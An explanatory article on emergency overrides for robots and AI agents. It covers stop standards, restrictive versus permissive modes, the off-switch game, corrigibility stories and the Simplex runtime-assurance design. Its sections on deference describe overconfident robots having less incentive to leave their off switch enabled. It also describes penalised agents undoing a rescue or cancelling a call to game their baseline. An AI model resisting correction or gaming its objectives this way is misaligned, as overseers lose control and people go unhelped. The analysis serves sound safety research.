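# Emergency overrides in robots and AI agents: when to depart from default behaviour, and how to keep the emergency mode separate

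## What an emergency override is

An emergency override is a mechanism that replaces a machine's normal control with another form of control during a crisis. Examples include the red stop button on a lathe and the system that drives the control rods into a nuclear reactor when a reading goes out of range. Overrides are harder to design for robots and software agents because machine learning now produces much of their normal control, and learned behaviour is hardest to predict in the situations where an override would matter.

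Definitions of an emergency vary. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, defines it as a "hazardous situation needing to be urgently ended or averted". Such a situation can come from a fault in the machine, or from a person's actions or an outside influence while the machine is working as designed. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the state's rules for self-driving cars, has a broader definition that covers any sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. It doesn't require the vehicle to have caused the emergency. This broader definition suits a robot in someone's home, where an emergency will often have nothing to do with the robot.

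### The laundry, the fall and the fire

Suppose a home-care robot works in the flat of an elderly woman who lives alone. It is carrying laundry to the washing machine when she collapses in the hallway. In a variant of this case, she is well but the kitchen catches fire.

An agent's *default policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses actions in ordinary operation. In this example, the robot's policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and the current chore and outputs motor commands many times a second. Training rewarded it for delivering laundry and penalised it for collisions, so it may treat a woman lying on the floor as one more obstacle to steer around.

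An *emergency mode* is a distinct way of choosing actions that takes precedence over the default policy while a crisis lasts. In the hallway, the robot might stop, set the basket down well away from her, call an ambulance and keep the line open. The *trigger* is the condition, signal or person that switches the robot into that mode. For the fall, it could be a wristband that registers a hard fall, an image classifier, a shout for help or a daughter watching through an app. For the fire, it could be the smoke alarm. Triggers can fail in two ways. A *false trigger* occurs if the woman lies down to look for an earring under the sofa and the robot calls an ambulance. A *missed emergency* occurs if she loses consciousness in her armchair and the robot carries on with the washing because she looks asleep.

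After the switch, a *backup controller* takes over. This is a component, usually simple, that engineers have checked in advance. The laundry robot's backup controller might be a short program that contains nothing about laundry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the familiar "levels" of self-driving, describes a similar case in a car. When one of the car's computing modules fails, the system engages a redundant module, which the car uses to bring itself to a safe stop.

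An emergency mode is a change in how a system operates, not just an urgent response. SAE International counts responses to safety-critical and time-critical events as part of a vehicle's normal operation, so a self-driving car that brakes hard for a child is still running on its default policy. In another of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left. The system corrects the car's position, then switches to a limp-home mode until it can stop safely. Likewise, a care robot that stops abruptly because a cat has run under its wheels is still following its default policy, but one that drops its chore and hands control to the ambulance-calling program has entered an emergency mode.

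### Doing less and doing more

In a *restrictive emergency mode*, the agent does less than usual, for example by stopping or retreating. In a *permissive emergency mode*, the agent may do things its designers or the law normally forbid, such as breaking a traffic rule.

Most emergency overrides in commercial machines are restrictive, meaning that they make the machine do less. MiR's *Types of stop*, a manual page for a mobile robot, lists three ways for the robot to stop. A normal stop leaves the moving parts connected to power. A protective stop starts automatically, for instance when a laser scanner detects an object inside the robot's protective field or the safety system detects a fault. Pressing an emergency stop button cuts power to all moving parts.

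The fire calls for a different kind of override, one that permits more than usual. Suppose the care robot is normally forbidden to unlock the front door, enter the kitchen while the stove is on, or take hold of the woman without her consent. A designer might want to lift all of those prohibitions when the smoke alarm sounds. Road law already contains small permissive modes of this type for people. The California DMV defines an "alternate route" as a temporary routing that the highway patrol or another authority may set up in an emergent situation. It can take large trucks along roads otherwise illegal for them, and it lasts only as long as the incident or closure. The same rules also include a restrictive mode, in which emergency officials can send a message directing a fleet of driverless cars to leave or avoid an area.

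The reason for keeping the two apart is what happens when the trigger is wrong. A false trigger of a restrictive mode usually costs some wet laundry in the hallway. A false trigger of a permissive mode can leave the front door standing open at three in the morning, or a frail person with a robot's gripper around her arm. So an argument that a robot should stop whenever it is in doubt gives very little support to the claim that it should break rules whenever it is in doubt, though both may go under the name of "emergency override". (Stopping has costs of its own, as anyone will find who has to get past a motionless robot in a narrow corridor during a fire.)

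How much a machine moves is a poor guide to which mode it is in. A car that crosses two lanes to reach the shoulder moves a lot, but if it signals and gives way, it does only what it was already permitted to do. Even the ISO emergency stop involves more than stopping the machine. It must leave other protective functions working, such as the release of trapped people and fire suppression, and on some machines it may reverse the motion, which matters if a press has just closed on someone's hand.

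### Minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the target state of a restrictive mode is called a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable state, usually stopped, meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. Its form depends on what has gone wrong and where the vehicle is.

SAE International and California DMV define it in almost the same words, and both include trips that *should* not continue as well as trips that cannot. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, lists typical reasons: mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, or a human driver who ignores a request to take over. The end states vary considerably. For a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault, Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* suggests a gentle stop on the hard shoulder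 with hazard lights on. For a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (its laser ranging sensor), it suggests stopping immediately. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance on United Nations rules, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on but does not prescribe how the vehicle gets there. Its examples include stopping in lane, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

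That latitude leaves it unclear whether a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) splits the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including defects in the driving system itself. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the driving system's own defects. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in lane is both, since no driving system could have done better. If a deer smashes the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in lane is the attainable condition, but the expected one was stopping on the shoulder, so the system has failed.

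The Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that the standard is circular without the split. SAE International distinguishes level 3 systems, which rely on a human to take over when something goes wrong, from level 4 systems, which must reach a minimal risk condition unaided. If that condition is whatever the system can manage, every system meets it, and any car that reliably stops somewhere qualifies for level 4. This argument seems right, and it also applies to the robot in the hallway. Suppose the woman disables the robot's camera as she falls. Stopping in the doorway may then be the best this robot can do, while an undamaged one would have backed out of the paramedics' way. A designer who judges the emergency mode only by what the damaged robot could do will never find a fault in it. The Center concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard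 to draw (it is unclear which side a brake actuator falls on, for example), and it is probably harder to draw on a care robot, which nobody drives by hand.

### Who overrides whom

People use the word "override" for at least three different things, and much confusion follows from running them together.

Sometimes a person stops the machine, as with the everyday emergency stop button. ISO requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The button must be available at all times and override every other operation in every operating mode. The stop must hold until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Depending on the risk assessment, the button either cuts power to the moving parts at once or brings them to a controlled halt before cutting power. ISO also requires that the person using the button should not have to weigh the consequences,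 so designers must make stopping safe beforehand. The standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. European law has extended the idea to machines with nobody at the controls. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the trade body CEMA, describes a supervisor who receives alerts from an autonomous mobile machine and can stop and restart it.

A woman lying unconscious in her hallway can't press a button, so in cases like hers the machine has to override its own policy. An everyday example of this kind of override is the automatic trip in an industrial plant. Engineers set a limit in advance for a measured quantity, such as the pressure in a vessel. When the reading crosses the limit, a safety system brings the process to a safe state, whatever the normal controller is commanding. An alarm usually sounds first so that an operator can try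 to correct the problem, because lost production makes trips expensive.

The equipment may be identical in the two cases. According to NRC's *Scram*, a glossary entry from the US nuclear regulator, either an automatic system or the reactor operator can shut a reactor down suddenly, usually by rapidly inserting control rods. The trigger differs, and often so does how the machine returns to normal operation. The MiR robot resumes two seconds after someone removes an object that its scanner detected. After an emergency stop, a person has to release the button and then press Restart.

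Some machines override a person, and automatic emergency braking is a mild example. As NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes it, the system detects an imminent crash and brakes if the driver has not, or adds force to the driver's own braking. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring carmakers to fit these systems to new light vehicles by September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a government freeze have left both the rule's deadline and its content in doubt. SAE International does not class emergency braking as driving automation, because the intervention is momentary and the person remains the driver throughout.

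In the care robot example, the woman comes round, is embarrassed, and orders the robot to hang up on the ambulance service, but the robot keeps the line open. If its ordinary rules require it to obey her, refusing is something it may not normally do, so the robot is in a permissive mode even though it has hardly moved. A long record of reliable stop buttons would be weak evidence for building such a robot, because a stop button gives a person more control over a machine and this override gives her less.

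### Why a learned policy makes the question harder

An engineer can read the rule behind an automatic trip and work out what will happen at the limit. For a learned policy, the main evidence is its behaviour on its training and test data, which contain few crises.

To illustrate how rare emergencies are with invented numbers, suppose a manufacturer records 100,000 hours of robots at work in homes, and a resident collapses in front of one of them every 20,000 hours. If each collapse lasts ten minutes, the recordings contain five collapses totalling 50 minutes, about one part in 120,000. Training that minimises the average error over all those hours does little to improve how the robot handles those 50 minutes, since a policy could handle every collapse disastrously and its average would barely change. Testing is harder still, because if the manufacturer sets aside a tenth of the recordings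 for it, the expected number of collapses in the test set is one half. Kitchen fires might not appear at all, let alone a fire that starts while the robot has a basket in its gripper.

Developers can partly address this by staging falls with actors, simulating fires, and giving rare events extra weight in training. For automated driving, UN News (2026) reports that new international regulations require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria, and require manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles in real-world use. A policy built on a large language model may also start with a good deal of written knowledge about fires and first aid, but finding out how much of that knowledge affects the motor commands requires the same scarce tests.

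The scarcity also affects the override. If the manufacturer trains a fall detector on the same recordings, the detector has only the same five falls to learn from, so a learned trigger may fail in the same cases as the default policy. The kitchen smoke alarm avoids this problem because it responds to particles in the air and needs no training data.

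## Whether a robot should depart from its default in an emergency

If the laundry robot follows its default policy, it may well steer around the woman in the hallway and carry on to the washing machine. Hardly anyone would defend that, but people disagree about how much the robot should do instead and how far it should rely on its own judgement.

### Harm by doing nothing

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. This law takes priority over the duty to obey orders. Asimov's robots therefore have an emergency override, so a robot on an errand must drop it when someone nearby is in danger.

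Asimov's "zeroth law" extends the same inaction clause to humanity as a whole. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) points out that "allow" is ambiguous in that clause, because it could mean harming people by inaction or merely failing to benefit them. The paper measures harm as how well off a person would have been if the agent had not acted, minus how well off she actually is. More generally, the baseline can be what would have happened if the agent had followed some specified reference policy.

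In the hallway case, the choice of reference determines whether the robot has harmed the woman. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 90% chance of full recovery if an ambulance comes within half an hour, and a 60% chance if her daughter finds her in the morning. A robot that carries on with the washing has done her no harm compared with an empty flat, but it has lowered her chance of full recovery by 30 percentage points compared with a care robot that calls for help. The second comparison seems the right one because her family bought a care robot.

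Similarly, common-law countries generally don't require a bystander to rescue a stranger, but they do place duties on people who have taken on someone's care. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies the duty of care, which requires precautions against foreseeable harms, to the developers who decide how AI agents will make choices. A fall in a frail elderly person's home is a highly foreseeable harm. But this duty applies to the manufacturer at the design stage, so it better supports preparing an emergency response in advance than letting the robot improvise one.

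People also seem to judge passivity in robots harshly. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports that when an adviser recommended inaction, participants assigned a mean blame of 5.26 to robots and 3.39 to humans, with very strong statistical evidence for a difference. When the adviser recommended action, the gap was smaller (4.16 for robots and 3.30 for humans) and the evidence was inconclusive. These ratings measure blame for advice rather than conduct, and blame of either kind is weak evidence about what a robot ought to do. But they suggest that a manufacturer can't rely on a robot's passivity to avoid blame.

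### Orders that would hurt someone

A robot may also need to depart from its default when a person tells it to do something dangerous. An article in The Conversation describes a robot car ordered to reverse while a dog sleeps behind it, and a kitchen robot told to lift a knife and walk forward while a chef stands in front of it. Neither order sounds harmful on its own, and the person giving it may not have noticed the danger.

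Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a mechanism for refusing such orders. They list five conditions that an order has to meet before a robot accepts it:

1. The robot knows how to do it.
2. The robot is physically able to do it.
3. The robot can do it now, given its other goals.
4. The person's role obliges the robot to obey.
5. The action violates no normative principle.

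A logical rule combines the last two:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)\wedge\neg\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\Rightarrow\text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

Robot $\alpha$ adopts goal $\varphi$ if it has an obligation to pursue $\varphi$ and no permission to refrain. Another rule gives it that permission whenever the goal is unsafe, meaning that it could harm an agent, including the robot itself.

In the demonstration, a person ordered a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a table to walk forward. The walking routine switched on the robot's sonar, detected no support ahead and failed, and the robot refused, giving the missing support as its reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the fact that there was no support, so it inferred that the step was unsafe and did not attempt it. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot accepted this as an exception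 and walked. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that this swaps Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot puts its own safety ahead of an order.

Briggs and Scheutz offer this as a proof of concept, and it has obvious gaps. Taken literally, "possibly harmed" would let a care robot refuse almost any request, including one to help a frail woman out of bed. The exception also depends on the robot believing a promise, which even a four-year-old can make.

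A more basic limit is that the rule only ever permits the robot *not* to do something. In the hallway nobody has given an order, and permission to put down the basket doesn't get an ambulance called. The mechanism therefore supports restrictive departures from the default and has little bearing on rescue. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, makes a broader case that AI teammates should be able to disobey when obedience would be unsafe or counterproductive. (The phrase "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide-dog training, in which a dog learns to refuse a command to step into traffic.)

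### Leaving one task for a rescue

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested the more active kind of departure in simulation. A rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid is ordered to save one particular victim. Four others are waiting, each with a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two people at once. Some cells are hazard zones, and entering one counts as breaking a norm. On its way, the vehicle may come within five cells of someone it was not ordered to save.

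The researchers ran five agents through the same 1,000 random scenarios. All five used the same planner and differed only in the rules for changing a plan partway through. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent completed its assigned rescue when hazard zones added no time.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescue completed |
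|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The Dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time afterwards. It saved an average of 1.54 people per run, against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which makes detours without that check. When each hazard cell added five time units, the Dutiful agent saved the most people, and the Amoral agent's completion rate fell to 72.6% because its short cuts through the hazards were now slow.

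This is decent evidence that an agent which checks its existing commitments before a detour can do better on both counts. However, some of the difference may come from a cap, because the Dutiful agent may make only one extra rescue per mission and the utilitarian-deontic agent has no such limit. The two agents with "utilitarian" in their names also compare the present state only with the state just after picking up the extra victim, so they give no weight to the assigned victim's death if it happens later. An agent that calculated further ahead would have turned down many of the same detours, so the result is only weak evidence against weighing consequences in general.

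The Dutiful rule would also be bad for the laundry robot. If the washing had to be in the machine by five o'clock, the robot could stop for the woman only if it could still meet that deadline. The rule works on the grid because both the task and the detour save lives. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that other domains would need their own repair rules, and a rule for the home would at least have to let the robot delay the laundry.

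### Reasons to stay with the default

The simulated vehicle knew every deadline and could calculate the exact effect of a detour. A real robot in a real fire has to guess, in a situation its training barely covered. *The Conversation* illustrates the difficulty with a ball thrown out of a window, which may land harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve and crash. A child may even trick the robot by pretending to play catch and then ducking.

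A robot that relies on guesses of this sort will also tend to overestimate the value of the intervention it chooses. Suppose it considers 20 unusual interventions, none of them actually better than waiting, and its estimate of each one's value is off by a random amount. The intervention with the highest estimate will usually look better than waiting, but only because the robot has overestimated its value. A more inventive robot considers more interventions, so it is more likely to find one that it badly overestimates. This problem would remain even if the robot detected emergencies perfectly.

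A robot that keeps to its default is also more predictable. If the woman's daughter and the paramedics know that the robot always stops, calls an ambulance and backs into the kitchen, they can plan around it. If it might also lift her mother, force a door or turn off the electricity, they have to watch the robot as well as the patient. And if a manufacturer ships the same software to 10,000 flats, any flaw in the robot's judgement will be present in all of them.

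Some mistakes also can't be undone. A mistaken ambulance call wastes a crew's time, while lifting someone with a broken neck may paralyse her. The worries about judgement, predictability and permanence therefore weigh heavily against lifting her and hardly at all against calling an ambulance. Whether a robot should depart from its default depends on the particular departure, since the same emergency can justify one and rule out another.

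### What it costs to ask first

A robot can guard against bad judgement by asking someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot gains by doing so. The robot in the paper is considering an action but is unsure of its value $U$ to the human. It can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

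A human who judges correctly lets the action proceed exactly when $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The advantage of waiting over the better of those two is

$$\Delta=\min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

A robot gains from a human's veto whenever it is unsure whether an action would be good or bad, because the veto gives it free information about which it is.

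In an emergency, the time the human takes to answer matters. The payoffs in the game leave out this delay, but it is easy to add a penalty for it. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to roll the woman onto her side, which helps if she is choking and harms her if she has injured her neck. Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise, and the daughter can watch through the robot's camera.

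- Acting now is worth $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$.
- Waiting is worth $0.7\times10+0.3\times0=7$, minus the cost of the delay.

Acting first is better only if the delay would cause a loss of more than 6 units. If each minute of delay loses one unit, the robot should wait for up to six minutes, even though it is 70% sure.

The threshold depends heavily on whether a mistake can be reversed. Suppose calling an ambulance has the same chance of doing the same good, but the daughter can cancel a mistaken call, which reduces the harm from a mistake from 20 to 2. Calling at once is then worth $7-0.6=6.4$, and it is better than waiting if the delay would do more than 0.6 of harm. The robot should make the call now and ask about the rest while the ambulance is on its way.

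The analysis so far assumes that the human judges correctly. If the daughter gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth $7-13e$ before subtracting the loss from delay. If one answer in ten is wrong, acting first is better once that loss exceeds 4.7. If about 46% are wrong, asking is no better than acting first, even if she replies instantly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. The woman on the floor may be similarly unable to judge if she is concussed and insists that she is fine.

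But the robot can also be wrong, and its mistakes do more damage when it acts alone. Suppose the true probability of a good outcome is 0.5, the robot estimates it at 0.7, and the delay from waiting would reduce the value of the outcome by 7. The robot calculates that acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so it acts. The true values are −5 for acting, −2 for waiting and 0 for leaving her as she is, so it has chosen the worst option.

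Later work on the game finds the same danger when a confident robot is paired with a fallible human. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows the human is irrational, has less incentive to defer, while one that is too uncertain defers too much to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. This is worrying for emergencies, because a learned model can be highly confident about a scene unlike anything in its training data.

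### Cora and the case where nobody can answer

Sometimes a robot has nobody to ask, or no time to ask. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written a series of short stories about such cases. The main character, Cora, is a robot servant owned by a man called Prince. He is her *principal*, the person she acts for and who may correct her. Cora is *corrigible*, meaning she is disposed to let her principal correct, redirect or shut her down, and to help him do so. Harms wrote the stories to convey what corrigibility is, and warns that they are not a model of how anyone should use a powerful AI.

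In one story, Cora notices a rusty nail sticking out of the garage wall. Prince could injure himself on it and fall ill. She checks that she can remove it without damaging the wall and that she could put it back if he wants it there. Then she takes it out, stores it somewhere safe and tells him.

In another, she is on her way to buy bread when a journalist corners her with questions about Prince and politics. She can't reach Prince, and doing nothing wouldn't help, because the journalist would draw conclusions even if she froze or walked off. She gives dull, polite answers, says she will come back tomorrow if nothing stops her, and hurries home to tell Prince before buying the bread. She also points out that he can prevent the second interview by ordering her to shut down.

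In the most violent of the four main stories, Prince has made his friend Harry a second principal. Prince gets drunk and threatens Harry with a knife. Cora normally avoids taking anything out of Prince's hands, but she disarms him because an injured Harry could not correct her and because Harry would consider it a mistake for her to stand by. She then checks whether she has understood the situation.

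The last of the four is harder to like. Cora has built a factory for Prince and discovers that a toxic by-product is accumulating. She suspects that the by-product could kill people and that Prince will tell her to ignore it. She still explains the options and their likely consequences to him, and leaves the decision to him.

Harms adds a gamble to distinguish corrigibility from simple helpfulness. An action has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to the principal and a 40% chance of being an irreversible mistake worth −100. The opportunity is brief and the principal can't be reached. The expected value is $0.6\times100-0.4\times100=+20$, so an agent that maximises the principal's expected benefit takes the gamble. Cora, the corrigible agent, declines unless her principal ordered the action beforehand and confirmed that he understood the risk.

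No obvious rule produces all five verdicts. Maximising Prince's benefit gives the wrong verdict on the gamble. "When in doubt, do nothing" gets the gamble right, but would leave the nail in the wall and the knife in Prince's hand. "Take only reversible actions" does better, because it is right about the nail, the disarming and the noncommittal answers to the journalist. But it has trouble with the factory, where Cora's deference may end in deaths. It also fails on another of Harms's stories, in which Prince orders Cora to kill a burglar and she obeys after warning him and suggesting that she disable the man instead.

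Harms's answer is that Cora acts to keep her principal able to correct her flaws and mistakes. This fits the stories fairly well. Prince can't correct her when he is sick, nor can Harry when he is wounded, but Prince can once he knows about the toxic waste. The burglar dies as the result of an informed order. The rule also explains why Cora doesn't secretly drug Prince to cure his drinking. He would be better at correcting her if he were sober, but she would be making the choice instead of him. Whether anyone can turn the rule into a formal design is a separate problem.

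However, the rule protects the principal's control, and it protects human life only when doing so also protects that control. It does protect the woman in the hallway, at least if she is the principal. She cannot correct anything while she is unconscious, and the daughter can cancel an ambulance call, so a robot like Cora would call one. The rule does not protect the people living downstream of the factory in this way.

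Harms's rule isn't enough to settle even the gamble, since declining is also irreversible if the opportunity won't return. Cora must be treating a loss she causes as worse than a gain she lets go. An agent that weights losses at more than 1.5 times their face value would also decline, because at exactly 1.5 the expected loss, $0.4\times150$, equals the expected gain of 60. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* suggests two ways developers might think about such attitudes. On the first, an agent owes its user an accurate prediction of what that user would choose, which for a bold user would mean taking the gamble. On the second, the agent harms the user by exposing them to an unreasonable probability of loss, and 40% may well be unreasonable whatever the user's temperament. Cora's refusal is closer to the second view.

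Inaction is the cautious choice only while the situation is stable, so her refusal doesn't carry straight over to emergencies. The gamble she refused assumes that doing nothing is worth zero. In the hallway, doing nothing might be worth −80. The same action would then be 180 better than doing nothing if it goes well and only 20 worse if it goes badly, and an agent would have to be extremely averse to loss to turn it down.

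### Penalties for changing the world

Some proposals for cautious agents nevertheless build a comparison with inaction into the reward. The aim is to stop a robot from breaking things on the way to its goal without anyone having to list every breakable thing in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the utility

$$U=u-\mu R$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures how different the world is from one in which nobody ever turned the AI on, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty.

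Under this rule, the laundry robot would not help the woman. If nobody had turned the robot on, she would lie in the hallway until morning and perhaps die. If the robot saves her, she goes on making phone calls, voting and arguing with her neighbours, and each of these differences can add to $R$. The task reward $u$ depends only on the laundry, so the rescue earns nothing and incurs a large penalty, and the robot delivers the washing instead. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same problem on a larger scale, where a single low-impact AI would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. They look for special arrangements that would let low-impact AIs have a large effect when people want one.

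Adding a reward for the rescue may not be enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. When the agent is penalized for differences from a baseline in which it did nothing from the start of the episode, it takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back. The vase breaks in that baseline, so the agent would keep incurring penalties for as long as the vase stayed intact. By the same logic, a robot rewarded for calling an ambulance could place the call and then cancel it.

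Krakovna and colleagues compare other baselines. One is the starting state, which penalises the agent for any irreversible change since it began work, whoever caused it. A robot under that rule would have a reason to save the woman, but also a reason to stop people eating. In their experiments, an agent with this baseline takes a dish of sushi off a restaurant conveyor belt before a hungry customer can have it. Another baseline is *stepwise* inaction, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. Each action is then penalised only once, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue later, though the rescue itself can still be penalised.

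Whether the agent is penalised for saving the woman depends on how it measures difference. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts only losses, meaning future states that the agent's action has made harder to reach. Saving her keeps many future states reachable, so it should incur little or no penalty. Attainable utility counts the absolute size of every change in what the agent could achieve, so it penalises gains as much as losses. But even relative reachability only removes the penalty, so a robot rewarded only for doing laundry still has no reason to stop and save her.

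Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that inaction is not always a safe baseline. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. They suggest that experts could design a safe reference policy instead, but concede that this is slow and sometimes impossible. They also note that penalizing all impact discourages unexpected benefits, such as an agent finding a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing another job.

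Adjusting the weight of the penalty does not solve the problem. Suppose that a rescue brings a reward of 50 and changes the world by 100 units, while a shortcut that breaks a vase brings a reward of 3 and changes it by 5. The weight must be above 0.6 to protect the vase but below 0.5 to allow the rescue, so no single weight does both. The designer could raise the reward for rescues to 500, but the robot may then come to prefer that emergencies happen.

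Lindner and colleagues mention a use of the penalty that suits emergencies better. A high value could prompt the agent to ask a person for feedback, whereas in the usual design it only deters the agent from acting. A robot about to roll an injured woman onto her side would then ask her daughter first, and it should wait less time for an answer the more harm a delay could do. For an act that somebody can cancel, such as the ambulance call, a designer could lift the penalty once the emergency begins. This requires an emergency mode separate from the robot's default policy.

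## Building the emergency mode apart from the task policy

The *Simplex architecture* is a standard engineering design for keeping an emergency mode separate from a policy that nobody can fully check. A high-performance controller does the ordinary work and may be too complicated to verify. A backup controller is simple enough to verify, but it usually does the job less well or just stops the machine. A switch, which must also be simple and verified, selects which controller runs the motors at each time step. In the care robot, the high-performance controller would be the neural network that delivers the laundry.

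*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) sets out the reasoning, and *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. She can still use the fast one if it works through a verified component that lets it move items but never add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, the component checks the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong or time has run out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct however badly the fast program behaves, even if that "program" is a person sorting by hand.

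A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is right. Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command would lead to. If it might not, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise the switch accepts it, without knowing whether it is right. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

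The high-performance controller can also be a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a case of *runtime assurance*, which means monitoring a system as it runs and handing control to a backup before it becomes unsafe. Simplex is one form of it. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work, applies the idea to software agents. Learned agents take the place of the high-performance controller, a validated solver or similar algorithm is the backup, and a rules engine switches between them.

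### Why nobody has to verify the learned policy

The safety argument depends on distinguishing a safe state from one that just hasn't broken a rule yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Let $A$ be the set of states that break no rule. Let $S$ be a set of states inside $A$ with one further property: if the machine is in $S$ and the backup takes over, the machine stays in $S$ for as long as the backup is in control. Written out, with $x(t)$ for the state at time $t$,

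$$x(t_0)\in S\ \Rightarrow\ x(t)\in S\ \text{ for all } t\ge t_0.$$

The argument then goes step by step:

1. The machine starts in $S$.
2. The learned policy proposes a command, and the switch predicts the state that it would lead to.
3. If that state is in $S$, the switch lets the command through, and the machine is still in $S$.
4. If it isn't, the backup acts instead, and by the property above the machine is still in $S$.

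Steps 2 to 4 repeat, so the machine never leaves $S$ and never breaks a rule. The argument holds whether the learned policy chose its command brilliantly, randomly or maliciously. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore describes the purpose of Simplex as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making the controller verifiable.

Suppose the care robot is rolling towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, its stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, which here is 0.5 metres, so $S$ contains every state in which the robot is at least its stopping distance from the wall. The switch runs ten times a second. At 0.65 metres from the wall, the learned policy outputs a command to keep the same speed, and the switch allows it because it would leave 0.55 metres. At the next check,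 the policy outputs the same command, which would leave only 0.45 metres, so the switch rejects it and the backup brakes. The robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

The prediction in step 2 is essential. If the switch had checked only the robot's current position, it would have allowed the second command, because 0.55 metres is still enough to stop in. By the next check, the robot would have had only 0.45 metres left, and even if it had braked then, it would have hit the wall at about 0.3 metres per second.

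Practical systems sometimes leave the prediction out. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a classical controller as the backup. They described the state by four numbers $\mathbf{x}$ (two angles and their rates of change) and estimated the recoverable states as those with

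$$\mathbf{x}^T P\,\mathbf{x}<1,$$

where the matrix $P$ gives the largest ellipsoid that they could fit inside the region from which the backup returns the pendulum to balance. The quantity on the left works as an index of danger, near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When a push drove the index up to 1, the backup took over, and the network got control back only once the index had fallen below 0.1.

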